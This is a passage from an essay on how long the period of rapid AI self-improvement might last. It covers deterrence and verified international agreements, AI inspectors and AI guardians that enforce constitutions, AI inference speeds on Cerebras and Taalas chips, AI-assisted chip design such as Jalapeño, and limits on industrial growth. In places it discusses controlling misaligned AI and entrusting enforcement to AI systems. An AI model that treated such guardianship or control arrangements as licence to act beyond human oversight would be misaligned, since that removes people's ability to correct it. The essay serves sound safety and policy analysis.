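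Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems doing research at machine speed could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They also say that many of the dangers critics see in MAIM, such as an attack based on poor intelligence, would exist in any race to superintelligence.

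Even if deterrence works at first, it gets harder to maintain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will eventually let a state build a dangerous AI without a huge, conspicuous data centre. If AI also makes computer systems hard to hack, missile strikes will be the only way left to threaten a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say the standoff is not meant to last for decades. Deterrence may therefore lengthen the window, but someone still has to use the extra time to reach a more durable arrangement.

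### An enforced agreement

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this has to include international cooperation. States could agree not to build AGI until it is safe, or agree on tests that every developer must carry out. They would need verification, to check whether each party complies, and enforcement, to add the penalty for violations that the table of payoffs lacks. Enforcement would have to be severe and respond even to small violations, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

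Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium hopeless because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They see a use for AI inspectors, which could read a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies, keeping everything else secret. These inspections could run continuously at AI speed. But both sides would first have to trust the inspectors, so the agreement would depend on the alignment of the AIs that enforce it.

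Negotiation is slower because governments have to settle terms, legislatures have to approve them, and in a democracy the public should have a chance to debate them. If a two-year negotiation begins when AI already thinks 50 times faster than people, AI will have had the equivalent of a century of research time by the end. Starting two years earlier would avoid using any of the window.

### What can be left to aligned superintelligence

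Many people would still prefer to align AI first and then ask it to solve everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this approach for some problems. If AI will soon be far better at finding new drugs, paying people to do much more of that work by hand today makes little sense. Rules for nanotechnology can probably wait too.

Other problems arise before AI can help solve them. People might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and if they also controlled a later superintelligence, others could hardly use it to restore the old balance of power. In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes long before the problem itself. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, for example, and those rules may affect how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Voters and boards usually choose leaders for years at a time,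 so the people in charge during the short period after AI begins to improve itself may take office before that period starts.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will control superintelligence. Two countries that each have some chance of controlling it might both prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything, but once one of them has control, it no longer has a reason to share.

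The conditions for secure alignment fall on different sides of this division. Working out how to build aligned successors is mostly research, which AI could take over if people can trust its results. Preventing everyone else from causing a catastrophe depends much more on treaties and institutions, and people would have to start on those before superintelligence can help. They can also prepare to use that help. For example, officials who work on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain cannot easily use the best AI models, and changing the rules in advance would save time when there is least of it.

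### Keeping goals stable for centuries

An agreement that permanently protects against misaligned AI has to outlast its signatories. Human institutions drift because their members die and later members read the founding documents differently. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that AGI could change this. Decision-makers could write a constitution, align an AGI so that it understands the text and aims to enforce it, and give it the power to do so. The paper says that such an institution could have extremely persistent effects, but does not express much confidence that anyone will create one.

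One technical reason to take the idea seriously is that people can copy the files that make up an AI exactly and store the copies in many places. If one copy is damaged or tampered with, the others can detect the difference and replace it. They could also ask an unaltered copy from the founding what the constitution meant. Such an institution would recover from many disturbances that would change a human one.

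Copying preserves mistakes too. If the original AI misunderstands its constitution, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way, so comparing the copies won't reveal the mistake. The guardian would also have to keep up with the systems it polices. It could become more capable, but then somebody would have to align each new version. Or it could prevent all other AI from surpassing it for as long as the arrangement lasts.

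## How much faster AI can think than people

How much research fits into the window depends on how fast AI thinks. People often estimate this by comparing the clock speed of a chip with the firing rate of brain cells, which greatly overstates AI's speed. Brain cells typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, while the clock in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. By this comparison, AI would think at least ten million times faster than people. At ten million times human speed, it would do a year of human work in about three seconds.

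### Why a chip's clock rate is not its thinking speed

The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that this division is wrong because a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the chip works through perhaps a hundred layers in order, because each layer starts from the output of the one before. In each layer, it multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) that it has to fetch from memory. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, fetching from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. If the model is spread across several chips, they also have to exchange results while producing each token.

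The essay goes on to estimate a top speed. A multiplication large enough to keep the GPU busy takes about 100 microseconds. A hundred layers with two multiplications each make 200 in sequence, so the time for one token is

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which gives 50 tokens a second. During those 20 milliseconds the chip can also work on many other users' requests. That raises throughput but not serial speed, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

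The estimate dates from when the H100 was Nvidia's latest chip, and engineers have since beaten it many times over. Its weak point is the figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication, which assumes that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. If every multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. In 2025, eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs passed 1,000 tokens a second for one user, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick*. They were running a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns in training. Better software alone made it four times faster. One method was to have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checked together instead of writing them one by one.

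### Speeds measured in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how many tokens a second one user receives. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) measured the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.6, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports the Kimi figure. The other figures come from the companies themselves: OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), an announcement by the chip maker Cerebras (2026), and the website of Taalas, a start-up that builds each chip around a single model. The last row is a simulation reported in The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

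| Chips | Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished | about 40 | OpenRouter |
| Standard, fast mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished | about 70, earlier over 100 | OpenRouter |
| Eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,038 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol (Ultrafast) | unpublished | up to 750 | OpenAI |
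| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| About 30 Taalas chips | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | about 12,000 | simulation |

Ordinary services still run close to the old estimate of 50 tokens a second. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than its standard service, which would put the standard service at about 54. The Blackwell result shows that GPUs can run much faster, so the low speed is largely a commercial choice.

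A fair comparison of chips has to use the same model. Cerebras reported in 2025 that Artificial Analysis had measured Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, which is 2.4 times the Blackwell figure. On Kimi K2.6, Cerebras was nearly seven times faster than the next-fastest provider and more than 65 times faster than the slowest, so the gain depends heavily on which provider it is compared with. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that the Kimi test used a private connection, so ordinary customers may see different speeds.

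AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas's chip runs eight to nine times as fast as Cerebras on the same eight-billion-parameter model and 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but notes that nobody had independently tested the chip. A model that small is also much too weak to do alignment research on its own.

Prices vary as much as speeds do. Opus 4.6 in fast mode costs six times the standard price. OpenAI has not published a price for Ultrafast, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), but an earlier price gives some idea of what a large model costs on wafer-scale chips. In 2024, Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second and planned to charge $12 per million output tokens. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, The Kaitchup gives prices per million tokens of ten cents on Cerebras and about 0.75 cents on Taalas. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI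 chip hype explained* (2026) puts the GPU price at 20 to 49 cents. Taalas's chip may therefore be both the fastest and the cheapest for customers who want the one model it runs.

### How specialised chips gain speed

For each new token, a GPU has to move the model's weights from separate memory chips to its arithmetic units. When the GPU serves only one user, those units are idle much of the time while the weights arrive.

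Cerebras shortens the distance data travels between memory and the arithmetic units by making a single chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that chip makers normally cut into many chips. About half of the chip's area is fast memory, right beside the arithmetic units. According to Xie and colleagues, data can leave this memory at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, thousands of times the rate of a GPU's main memory. A large model needs several wafers, and every token has to cross from one to the next, so the links between wafers also affect speed. Cerebras says its CS-4 system cuts the delay at each crossing from five microseconds to as little as two.

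Taalas goes further and builds the model's weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to load them. According to AI Central, the company's chief executive says a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. The chip produces 17,000 tokens a second, or one every 59 microseconds, which is less than the old estimate for one matrix multiplication.

### What the extra speed costs

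One drawback of serving fewer people at a time is lower throughput. Once a GPU has fetched a set of weights, it can use them for a hundred requests almost as easily as for one, so handling fewer requests together wastes some of its capacity.

It is uncertain how much throughput is lost when AI runs faster. According to one estimate quoted in a forum discussion, AI would think about five times faster than people at a GPU's most efficient setting, and cutting throughput by some factor would raise speed by the square of that factor. Giving up four-fifths of the throughput would then make AI 125 times faster than people. The price of Opus 4.6's fast mode suggests a greater loss, since customers pay six times as much for at most two and a half times the speed. But part of that price is profit, and Xie and colleagues believe fast mode is Anthropic's highest-margin product.

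Memory is the main constraint for Cerebras. Its WSE-3 wafer holds 44 gigabytes, whereas one current GPU package holds 288. Xie and colleagues calculate that the price of 24 Cerebras systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which have about 100 terabytes of memory, compared with about one terabyte for the 24 wafers. Memory also has to hold the text that a model is working on. In May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of text at once, and almost half of the 432,000 requests that Xie and colleagues collected from AI coding tools were longer. A research agent that reads papers, code and its own earlier results would often run into the same limit.

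Newer manufacturing methods no longer make this kind of memory much smaller, so Cerebras cannot rely on them to fit much more of it on a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Cerebras's plan to stack a second layer of memory on top of the wafer, two generations from now. Large models such as Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol can already run fast on several wafers, but each wafer then serves fewer users than GPUs that cost the same.

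Taalas gives up flexibility. Its chip is about as large as Nvidia's H100 but holds only eight billion parameters, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 would need about 30 chips, according to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*. Customers can adjust the model's behaviour with small adapters, but replacing the model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make. This is a serious drawback for an AI that improves itself through software, because each successor would involve another wait for chips, whereas engineers can load a better model onto a Cerebras wafer at once.

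AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, still takes the idea seriously. It agreed to buy Taalas in August and plans to use Taalas's technology alongside ordinary GPUs (AMD, 2026). The Russian-language report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) says that AMD has completed the purchase but has not announced when any product will go on sale.

### How much more custom hardware could add

In a forum discussion about whether AGI would depend on unusual hardware, one writer doubted that custom chips would make AGI more than 100 times faster than other major AI companies' hardware would, and was willing to bet on less than ten times. The other participant had no firm view, but could more easily imagine a hundredfold gain from replacing GPUs with chips designed for one algorithm than from later switching to more exotic processors, such as ones that compute with light.

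Independent measurements on large models support the bet, with speed gains of 2.4 times on Llama 4 Maverick and nearly seven times on Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's figure of 14 times compares Ultrafast with its slow standard service. Ultrafast is less than six times as fast as OpenAI's fast mode, which runs at up to two and a half times the standard speed. The bet looks worse for smaller models. Cerebras claims up to 30 times the speed of GPUs on a 120-billion-parameter model, and Taalas's gain of 74 times on Llama 3.1 8B is close to the writer's upper limit. If Taalas's simulation of DeepSeek R1 proves accurate, gains of that size will extend to large models too. Even then, a company would keep its advantage only until its rivals bought the same chips.

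A commenter under the clock-speed essay, who works on AI accelerators, thinks engineers could physically build a much faster machine. Each of a model's weights would have its own multiplying circuit, so the machine would never reuse a circuit or fetch a weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The commenter calculates that the machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

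One commenter objects that light is too slow for AI to think a million times faster than people. A single chip with as many multiplying circuits as the brain might need would be more than a kilometre across, and signals could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. The commenter would instead use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but signals between them would still take time, and each layer would still have to wait for the one before. The commenter also expects that nobody would build the machine commercially, because the same silicon earns more when many users share it at slower speeds. The million-fold figure is therefore a claim about physical limits, and nobody has shown a practical way to reach it.

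Fast chips might also shorten training, which until now has counted as slow work that faster thinking cannot speed up. Companies train their models on huge numbers of GPUs in parallel. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* considers what would happen if researchers found a better training method whose steps had to run one after another. A company whose chip ran each step 50 times faster could finish in half a year what would take its rivals 25 years on GPUs. The essay puts the chance of such a shift below 25 per cent. If it happened, the first company to own enough fast chips would gain a very large lead in capability research, and could use that lead to spend far more time on alignment.

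### From tokens to human working time

A commenter on the clock-speed essay estimates that 50 tokens are about 20 words and that a fast typist writes about one word a second. On that basis, 125 tokens a second is 50 times the typist's speed. Opus 4.6 at its standard speed writes 16 times as fast as the typist, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast writes 300 times as fast. Most adults read about four words a second, so the same two services are only 4 and 75 times as fast as a reader. Another commenter counts lines of code and finds that 50 tokens a second is over 100 times the output of an average programmer, but concedes that much of the code models wrote at the time was routine.

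None of these is a measure of thinking. A mathematician may spend a month on a one-page proof that a typist can copy in ten minutes. An AI model also writes out much of its reasoning before it answers, and it may write thousands of tokens pursuing an approach that fails.

The time taken to finish the same task is a better measure. If a person needs eight hours for a piece of research, an AI has to finish it in 9.6 minutes to be 50 times faster, using only the tokens it can write in that time. At 40 tokens a second, it can write about 23,000. At 750 tokens a second, it can write 432,000, or about 207,000 if it also has to wait five minutes for a program to run.

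*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras tests in which Ultrafast completed tasks from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional office work, 5.6 times faster than the same model without it. This is much less than the advertised 14 times. Diario TI lists the likely reasons: the token rate does not include the time to process the input, produce the first token, use tools or communicate with other systems.

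Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of these delays. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout and the whole task went 5.6 times faster, about 11.5 per cent of the original time did not speed up. Even if writing took no time, the whole task would then go only 8.7 times faster than on the standard service. The share that did not speed up may be smaller, because 14 times is a maximum that the model may not have reached during the test.

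The gap between writing speed and time to finish a task also appears when the models differ. Er reports that Ultrafast writes 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but in Cerebras's test it finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, only seven times faster. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Part of the difference may come from how much each model writes before it answers.

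A model that writes more slowly can still solve a difficult problem sooner. In the clock-speed discussion, one participant says that GPT-4 took longer over each token than GPT-3.5 but thought faster on difficult tasks because its thinking was better. The same participant mentions the chess programs of 1997, which examined positions much faster than any person could but, on an ordinary computer, needed far more time per move than the best players to play as well.

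### Whether 50 times human speed is plausible

A 50-fold speedup looks too high for research on an ordinary service. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol write about 16 to 22 times faster than a typist, not counting time lost to tools and failed attempts. The speedup could be higher for simple tasks. One commenter under the clock-speed essay thought the language models of the time were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at tasks both could do.

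On Cerebras's chips, an AI could plausibly work 50 times as fast as a person during stretches that consist of thinking and writing. Whether it could do so for whole tasks depends on its speed on the ordinary service. If Ultrafast makes a task 5.6 times faster, the AI must already be about nine times as fast as a person for the total to reach 50. That seems achievable for well-defined programming or writing tasks that the model usually gets right. Nobody has shown it for research that takes people months, and the comparison is meaningless for projects the AI cannot finish.

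Taalas's chip runs far more than 50 times as fast as a person thinks, however tokens are counted, but the only model demonstrated on it is too weak for alignment work. Before the company's sale to AMD, Financial Express reported that Taalas planned a second-generation chip for the largest models by the winter of 2026.

Even where such speeds are possible, few AI systems can run at them yet. OpenAI offers Ultrafast only to selected customers, and Cerebras is to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages until 2028. This limited capacity makes the 300,000 fast copies in *AI 2027* much harder to provide than the 40 fast researchers in Soares's example.

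## How quickly AI could get better hardware

An AI system that designs a faster chip gains nothing from it until a factory has made it and somebody has installed it in a data centre. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows roughly how long this takes. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom and used its own AI models to speed up the work. When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, it said that going from design to production took nine months, but that covers only the middle of the process.

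### From architecture to data centre

Engineers first choose the architecture, which includes how much memory the chip has and how data moves between its parts. Then they write the circuits as code in a hardware description language, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). In a step called verification, they check, mostly in simulation, that the circuits do what they should. Software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. After some final checks, the company sends the layout to the factory, which is called tape-out.

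The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. Packaging joins each finished chip to its memory and to the connections it needs. Engineers then get software running on the first samples while the factory makes more, and suppliers build the chips into servers.

| Stage | Time on record | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | about 7 months for Jalapeño | most of the architecture work |
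| Circuit design and verification, up to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18 to 24 | much of it, but not the running of simulations |
| Fabrication | 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips | very little |
| Packaging and testing | about 6 weeks | very little |
| From first samples to first installed systems | about 7 months planned for Jalapeño | the software work |
| Installation in large numbers | during the following year for Jalapeño | planning, but not manufacture |

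*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months. The RTL work took nine of them, and the figure for hiring and architecture is the remainder, about seven months. The usual 18 to 24 months comes from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. The times for fabrication and packaging are general figures that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, gave in 2021. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the first chips came back from the factory in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects a limited number of systems by the end of the year and more capacity in 2027.

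Some press reports make the gain from AI look larger than it was. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares the nine months with the two to three years such a chip usually takes from concept to tape-out. But the nine months start at the first RTL code. Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hiring, roughly half to two-thirds of the usual time.

Nobody knows how much of that saving came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it. The team was small, averaging fewer than 100 people, and Ho gives much of the credit to its talent. The team also avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips. Ho promises that the next design will go faster than it would without AI, but not that it will take nine months.

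### How much time faster thinking could save

Suppose that circuit design takes nine months and that another 12 months pass before the chips are running in a data centre. If an AI did all the design work at 50 times human speed, the nine months would shrink to five and a half days. The whole project would still take just over a year, only 1.7 times faster than before.

Even five and a half days is optimistic, because the speed of simulations and checks depends on the computers that run them. Before tape-out, OpenAI used standard checking programs from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and Ho sees no real alternative to them today.

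Better thinking can save factory time by getting the design right the first time. OpenAI has already revised Jalapeño once, and the new version reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt. The gain is so large that Tom's Hardware suspects oversights in the first design, whether by people or by AI. A company that finds such an oversight after tape-out has to send a corrected design through the factory and wait again. An AI with decades of research time might find it before tape-out.

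AI can also shorten the work that begins when the samples arrive. Infobae describes a test in which OpenAI's models rewrote the software for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to each other. Within about 40 hours, the software's performance rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94%.

An AI that designed a new chip every week would still not get new chips that often. Ho doubts that OpenAI will tape out chips back to back, even though it could design them quickly, because a chip that is 2% better does not justify replacing installed ones. He also expects to wait for new manufacturing techniques to mature. Tom's Hardware reports that the second chip is close to tape-out, and HotHardware gives the chip's reported date as 2028. If both are right, the wait after tape-out will again be a year or more.

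### What AI has designed so far

AI has helped lay out chips for years. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system now called AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, which shows that they work in manufactured hardware.

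Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that an older optimisation technique often did better. Google replied that the team had left out the pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had used far too little computing power. *Nature* investigated the criticism and kept Google's paper in publication with an addendum. Google's use of the layouts does not show that AlphaChip is better, because another method might have produced layouts that worked just as well.

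AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best. In 2025 it found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to include the simplified circuit in a coming chip. This changed one circuit in a chip that people had designed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists improvements to production circuits among AlphaEvolve's results.

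OpenAI's models made changes of the same kind to Jalapeño, but more of them. OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced the area of the standard circuit elements by about 13% in the part of the chip that handles general parallel calculations and by 10% in the part that multiplies matrices. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and gave its result in one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers confirmed on the finished chips that these changes work.

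OpenAI has also worked with AMD, using AI models to improve the circuits of AMD's next leading GPU. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% over circuits AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, but OpenAI reports no measurements from finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, OpenAI has not disclosed which models it used.

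AI agents can already produce a complete design for a simple processor. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin report that their agent turned 219 words of requirements into a layout ready to send for manufacturing in 12 hours, without human help. The processor should run at 1.48 gigahertz and be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop processor that they date to 2011. It would fit into a square 70 micrometres wide, about the width of a human hair, whereas a large AI chip is a few centimetres across. These results come from design software, and Krishna and colleagues do not report having the processor made.

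*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that improved a small processor and tested each version on real hardware rather than only in simulation. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This avoids the months it takes to make a new chip, although an FPGA runs much more slowly than a chip made for the same design. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

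OpenAI tested five of its models on two small processors, only in simulation. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average scores. All five models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one, but this may be because they left out features that the test did not reward and that some products would need.

A start-up called Architect Labs claimed in August 2026 that AI had designed almost all of one of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports the claim but adds that human engineers still define architectures and make the fundamental decisions. So no one has yet shown that AI can design a whole advanced AI chip by itself. But progress is quick, and according to Infobae, OpenAI says the models it used towards the end of the Jalapeño project were close to operating some of the design tools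 by themselves.

### Better designs, better processes and more factories

The quickest way to improve hardware is to design a better chip, because existing factories can make it. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes OpenAI's chip on its 3-nanometre process, which was already in production for other customers. OpenAI measured the chip's peak performance per watt at 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*. Davidson and colleagues allow many months for bringing new chip technology into use, but a small change can take less time. Taalas, for example, needs two months for a new model.

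Developing a better manufacturing process, which might make transistors smaller or use new materials, requires physical trials. If a full trial takes 14 weeks in the factory and each depends on the result of the last, four trials take more than a year. Engineers can save time by testing single steps on partly finished wafers, but they eventually have to test the whole process.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that, over the long run, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year. At that rate, a 50-fold improvement takes almost ten years. An AI could achieve it in one year only if it made the whole process, including the trials, ten times faster.

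*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could learn much more from each trial. If experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of research to choose the best experiments and analyse their results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. This would reduce the number of trials, perhaps drastically, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

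More factories would raise throughput but not serial speed, and Davidson and colleagues expect a new chip factory to take years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. It also mentions that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, but that factory makes cars. A chip factory needs much cleaner rooms and specialised machines that only a few companies can supply.

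Chips also need memory, which comes from other factories. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that demand from AI had already caused a memory shortage in 2026. A new chip factory would be of limited use unless memory production also grew.

### How fast industry could grow

These delays apply if people build the factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that industry could grow much faster if AI and robots did almost all the skilled work. Today, more machines are of little use without more people to operate them. Robots that could mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots would remove this limit, and each new factory could help to build the next. Growth would start slowly, because today's robots are still about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person" and people would have to help build the first capable ones.

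The paper makes two rough estimates of the speed. In one, automated factories could double their number in two years if they all built new factories, but only three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, which means it doubles about every two and a half years.

The other estimate starts from the price of robots. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and might do five times the work of a person who earns $50,000 a year, because it can work day and night. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all of that on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year.

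However quickly a robot earns back its price, the number of robots can grow only as fast as factories can make them. The paper recognises this limit. The estimate also assumes that a robot earns as much as human workers do today, but that income would fall as robots became common. The estimate seems more useful as an argument that investors would pay for rapid growth than as a forecast of how rapid that growth would be.

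The paper bases its highest possible growth rates on biology. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, and duckweed, a small floating plant, in less than two days. One bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. The paper uses these examples as evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly. It does not predict that industry will grow this fast, and it acknowledges that industry faces constraints, such as planning permission, that organisms do not.

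In 2023, the LessWrong commenter who defended the argument from speed predicted even faster growth. They expected that after months of improving their software, AIs would know enough to design large-scale biotechnology that could build physical infrastructure, with a doubling time of hours. The commenter thought this was possible even if nanotechnology was not.

The table shows how long ten doublings, which multiply an initial stock by about a thousand, would take at each of these rates. It uses six hours for the commenter's "hours".

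| What doubles | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed biotechnology | 6 hours | 2.5 days | conjecture |
| Duckweed | 2 days | 20 days | observation |
| Fruit flies | 1 week | 10 weeks | observation |
| Robots | 6 months | 5 years | estimate from prices |
| Automated factories | 2.5 years | 25 years | estimate from building times |

The commenter offered no experiment or calculation to support the doubling time. Bacteria can copy themselves within minutes, but duckweed, which is large enough to see, grows more slowly than the conjecture requires. Neither makes anything like a chip, which needs extremely pure materials and billions of transistors in exact positions.

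One point in favour of the conjecture is that anything that doubles within hours is also quick to test, so its designers could try many versions in a month without waiting for a factory. But somebody would first have to design an organism that builds useful things, and nobody has shown that any amount of thinking would be enough for that without long laboratory work.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect slower physical progress. They write that work requiring physical manipulation, such as making better AI chips, "cannot be sped up arbitrarily" and will dampen self-improvement. This is consistent with the estimates for robots and factories, since a doubling time of six months is also a limit. Their statement is hard to dispute, but they do not say how large the delay would be, or whether better chips would take three months or three years.

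Most of this growth would come too late to affect a window of one year. If robots doubled every six months, there would be four times as many at the end of the year. If factories doubled every two and a half years, their number would grow by about a third. Only growth at biological speed would transform industry within the year, and the evidence that such growth is possible is the weakest.

### What AI could do while it waits

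If an AI working at 50 times human speed sends a new chip design to the factory and the chips are in use one calendar year later, the AI has had 50 years of research time in between. Each additional month of delay at the factory adds a little over four years.

If nobody can build a dangerous successor without the new chips, this delay is very good for alignment. If all of the 30-year chain of research from the earlier examples could be sped up, it would finish with almost five months left to check the results before the chips arrived. But if five per cent of it could not be sped up, the factory would have to take more than twice as long for the research to finish before the chips arrived.

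But the software loop runs during the same year. At three months per training run, a company could train four generations of AI in sequence before the first new chip arrived. In the earlier example, if existing chips are enough to speed up all ten years of capability research, the dangerous successor appears after 2.4 months, so the wait for new chips gives no protection.

Existing chips may well be enough for AI to produce a dangerous successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, AI running on a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. This estimate measures the amount of research AI could do, not whether that research could produce a dangerous successor without better hardware. Still, anyone whose plan relies on the factory delay needs some reason to think it could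 not.

The effect of better hardware also depends on whether it is built to train models or only to run them. Jalapeño runs models but is not designed to train new ones, so OpenAI will still depend on Nvidia and others for training, as Axios notes. Chips like it could let AI systems do more research without speeding up the training of their successors as much. They could still speed up training somewhat, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, and these chips can do that part.

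Hardware would still change during the year. Companies order chips long before they need them, so chips that people had designed earlier would keep arriving while the AI waited for its own. OpenAI plans to install more Jalapeño systems throughout 2027 and already has two further generations in development. A slow factory delays only the hardware that AI designs after the window opens, so to stop all hardware progress for a year, somebody would also have to hold back the chips already on order.

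## Models and forecasts of how long the window would last

If AI can become dangerous on the chips it already has, slow chip production will not extend the window, and its length will depend on how quickly the software loop produces successors that people cannot control. Nobody has seen this loop run without people. The estimates come from forecasters' judgement and from economic models that researchers have tested only on human research.

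### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of how research improves a technology. For AI software it takes the form

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

*S* is the level of AI software (in Amdahl's law, it was the speed of thought). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say *S* has doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. *R* is research input, the work that goes into improving the software, and *c* is a constant that sets the initial pace.

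The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. λ is usually lower, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

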